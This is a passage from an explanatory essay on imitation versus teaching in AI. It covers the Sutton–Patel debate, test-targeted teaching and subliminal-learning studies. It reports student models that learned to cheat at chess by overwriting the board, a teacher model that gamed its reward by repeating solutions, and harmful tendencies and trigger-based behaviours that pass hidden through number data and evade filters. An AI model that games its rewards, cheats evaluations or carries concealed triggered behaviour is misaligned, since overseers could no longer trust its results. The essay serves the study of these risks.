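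### Whether imitation is a good place to start

Even if copying people is safe, it could be the wrong way to build a capable machine. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, takes this view in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel later replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. They disagree about children and about language models, and someone could agree with Sutton on one and Patel on the other.

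Sutton says that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to follow. A baby may want to make a sound it has heard, but nobody has shown it which movements produce that sound. He also says that psychologists recognise prediction and trial and error, but not imitation, as basic ways animals learn, and that school is a late exception. This is a sweeping account of psychology, since Michael Tomasello, for one, treats imitative learning as a distinct form of human learning.

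Patel replies with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps adjust what they did. Sutton agrees, but considers this a small addition to trial and error, so they mostly disagree about how much imitation matters. Patel also concedes that people don't learn their culture by predicting the next word, so the seal hunt is only a loose analogy for training a language model.

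Sutton objects that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, a model gets no signal in ordinary conversation about whether it said the right thing, because it has no goal that would make one answer right. He therefore denies that imitation can give a model useful prior knowledge, since there is no truth for that knowledge to be about. He also appeals to the history of the field. He says researchers who began with human knowledge became attached to it, and methods that learned from experience and used more computation outperformed theirs.

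Patel judges a model of people by whether it helps a machine learn from rewards afterwards. He points to models that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, and says that nobody could have trained them to do this from scratch. He also notes that AlphaGo, which began with human games, and AlphaZero, which did not, both became better at the board game Go than any person. AlphaZero was the stronger program, and Patel takes this to mean that human examples stop being useful at a large enough scale, not that they do harm. He grants Sutton that language models don't keep learning once in use, that they train on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of experience, and that human data will run out.

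Experiments described earlier support both Patel and Sutton, in different circumstances. Reinforcement learning alone made no progress on very hard maths problems, as Patel would expect, but in Poisoned Doors a learner did worse if it copied the expert first, as Sutton would expect. Starting with imitation seems to help if the copied behaviour sometimes earns the reward, and to hurt if it keeps the learner away from actions that would earn it.

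Sutton's alternative to imitation is a machine that tries things and sees what works, "not by help from another agent", so his criticism of imitation is not an argument for teaching. If he is right, choosing better demonstrations would only improve a method that learning from experience will eventually replace.

### Lessons aimed at a test

A teacher can't maximise $J(A(d))$ directly, because nobody can observe everything the learner will do. She has to rely on a measure such as a test score, and the lesson that raises the score most may not be the best one for the task.

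Suppose the coffee robot is tested only on mornings when the jar is full. A robot drilled on the jar scores as well as one that has also learned about the tin in the cupboard, but it does worse in real use, when the jar is sometimes empty. A teacher who is rewarded for test scores will drill the robot if drilling is quicker. An expert who just wants coffee can't tailor her performance to a test she has never heard of, but an engineer who selects her recordings by test score can reintroduce the problem.

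There is some evidence of this with language models. Sakana AI's teacher model repeated solutions instead of explaining them when its reward depended only on how likely the student found those solutions. Testing the students on other problems revealed the failure.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model plays against a chess program that it can beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on another model's output, which contained only numbers, won 43.2 percent of their games. They had learned to cheat, but anyone who looked only at the wins would conclude that they had learned chess.

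### Traits that the examples don't show

Cloud and colleagues discovered this kind of transfer and described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls, for example. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
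4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on the numbers.
5. The researchers ask this student to name its favourite animal.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the student chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, while students of a neutral teacher did so 12 percent of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026), a press report on the study. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from harmful teachers the same way.

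*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings that help explain the effect. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a few places in the lists where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. When they left those places out of the training, most of the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction works much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Because the student is a copy of the same network, a change that reproduces the teacher's numbers can also give the student the teacher's preference for owls.

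Researchers disagree about how robust this transfer is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network, and not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions that precede each conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the instructions it had trained with and 12.9 percent without them, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, gave the teacher its trait by adding a vector directly. The trait then passed to students in all four models they tested, even when they trained all the parameters. Giving the teacher its trait through a written instruction worked in only one. The fragility may therefore come from giving the teacher its trait by a weak method.

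A student can also learn a different trait from the one its teacher has. Amjith and colleagues told some teachers to hate cats. Those teachers' students named a cat as an animal they love in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model. The students had mostly learned to mention cats. For the colour crimson, however, the students' answers did reflect whether the teacher loved or hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences that are similar to the teacher's but not the same.

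Skills can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent in the best setup. A student built on a different model gained nothing. They also trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on these teachers' probabilities for number sequences answered in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't claim that such transfer matters in commercial training.

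Choosing a teacher from another model family does not fully protect a student from the teacher's biases. Draganov and colleagues used text that was more open-ended than lists of numbers and passed biases between families such as Gemma and GPT, even after removing every specific mention of the bias. Filters mostly failed to catch it, even when they targeted the specific bias. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that simple numerical summaries of the text worked better and could reveal the topic of the bias.

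In all these experiments, the student copied a teacher's output. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student is safer if it writes its own text and the teacher only scores it. The researchers first trained LLaMA teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then trained the students on harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of the students' answers after training that were coherent but harmful. The original model's rate was 6.7 percent and the teachers' was 83.3 percent.

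| How the student trained | Requests on many topics | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for that text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Writing its own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2 | 24.5 |

On general requests, students trained by on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own answers, picked up more harmful behaviour than students that copied the teacher's text. On-policy distillation often teaches skills better than copying too. Removing the student's harmful answers before each update made no difference. However, the requests were more closely related to the test questions than lists of numbers are to owls, and training on maths problems passed on much less harm. Training harmful students with an aligned teacher brought them back to nearly their original level with any of the three methods.

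This is a risk of learning from models, whether or not they are trying to teach. Readers have some chance of seeing the faults in human writing. A person also doesn't share a network with the student, and hidden transfer is most consistent when teacher and student do, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Copies of one AI would share a network, and Sutton warns that an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn could be corrupted by absorbing what they bring back.

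### Passing on the goal

The main argument for accepting these risks is that teaching, unlike copying, can convey what a person wants and not only what she did. On simulated maps, robots inferred rewards more accurately from instructive demonstrations, whether by programs or people.

A machine pursuing a mistaken goal can do more harm than a clumsy imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover machines that pursue goals. Supporters of assistance games answer that the machine should stay unsure of the goal and keep learning from the person, as the Minecraft assistant did on a small scale. The experiments with maps tested only simple rewards that the researchers had written themselves. The claims that a better understanding of people's goals would make a much more powerful machine safe, and that a perfect imitator would be safe, are still arguments rather than experimental results.
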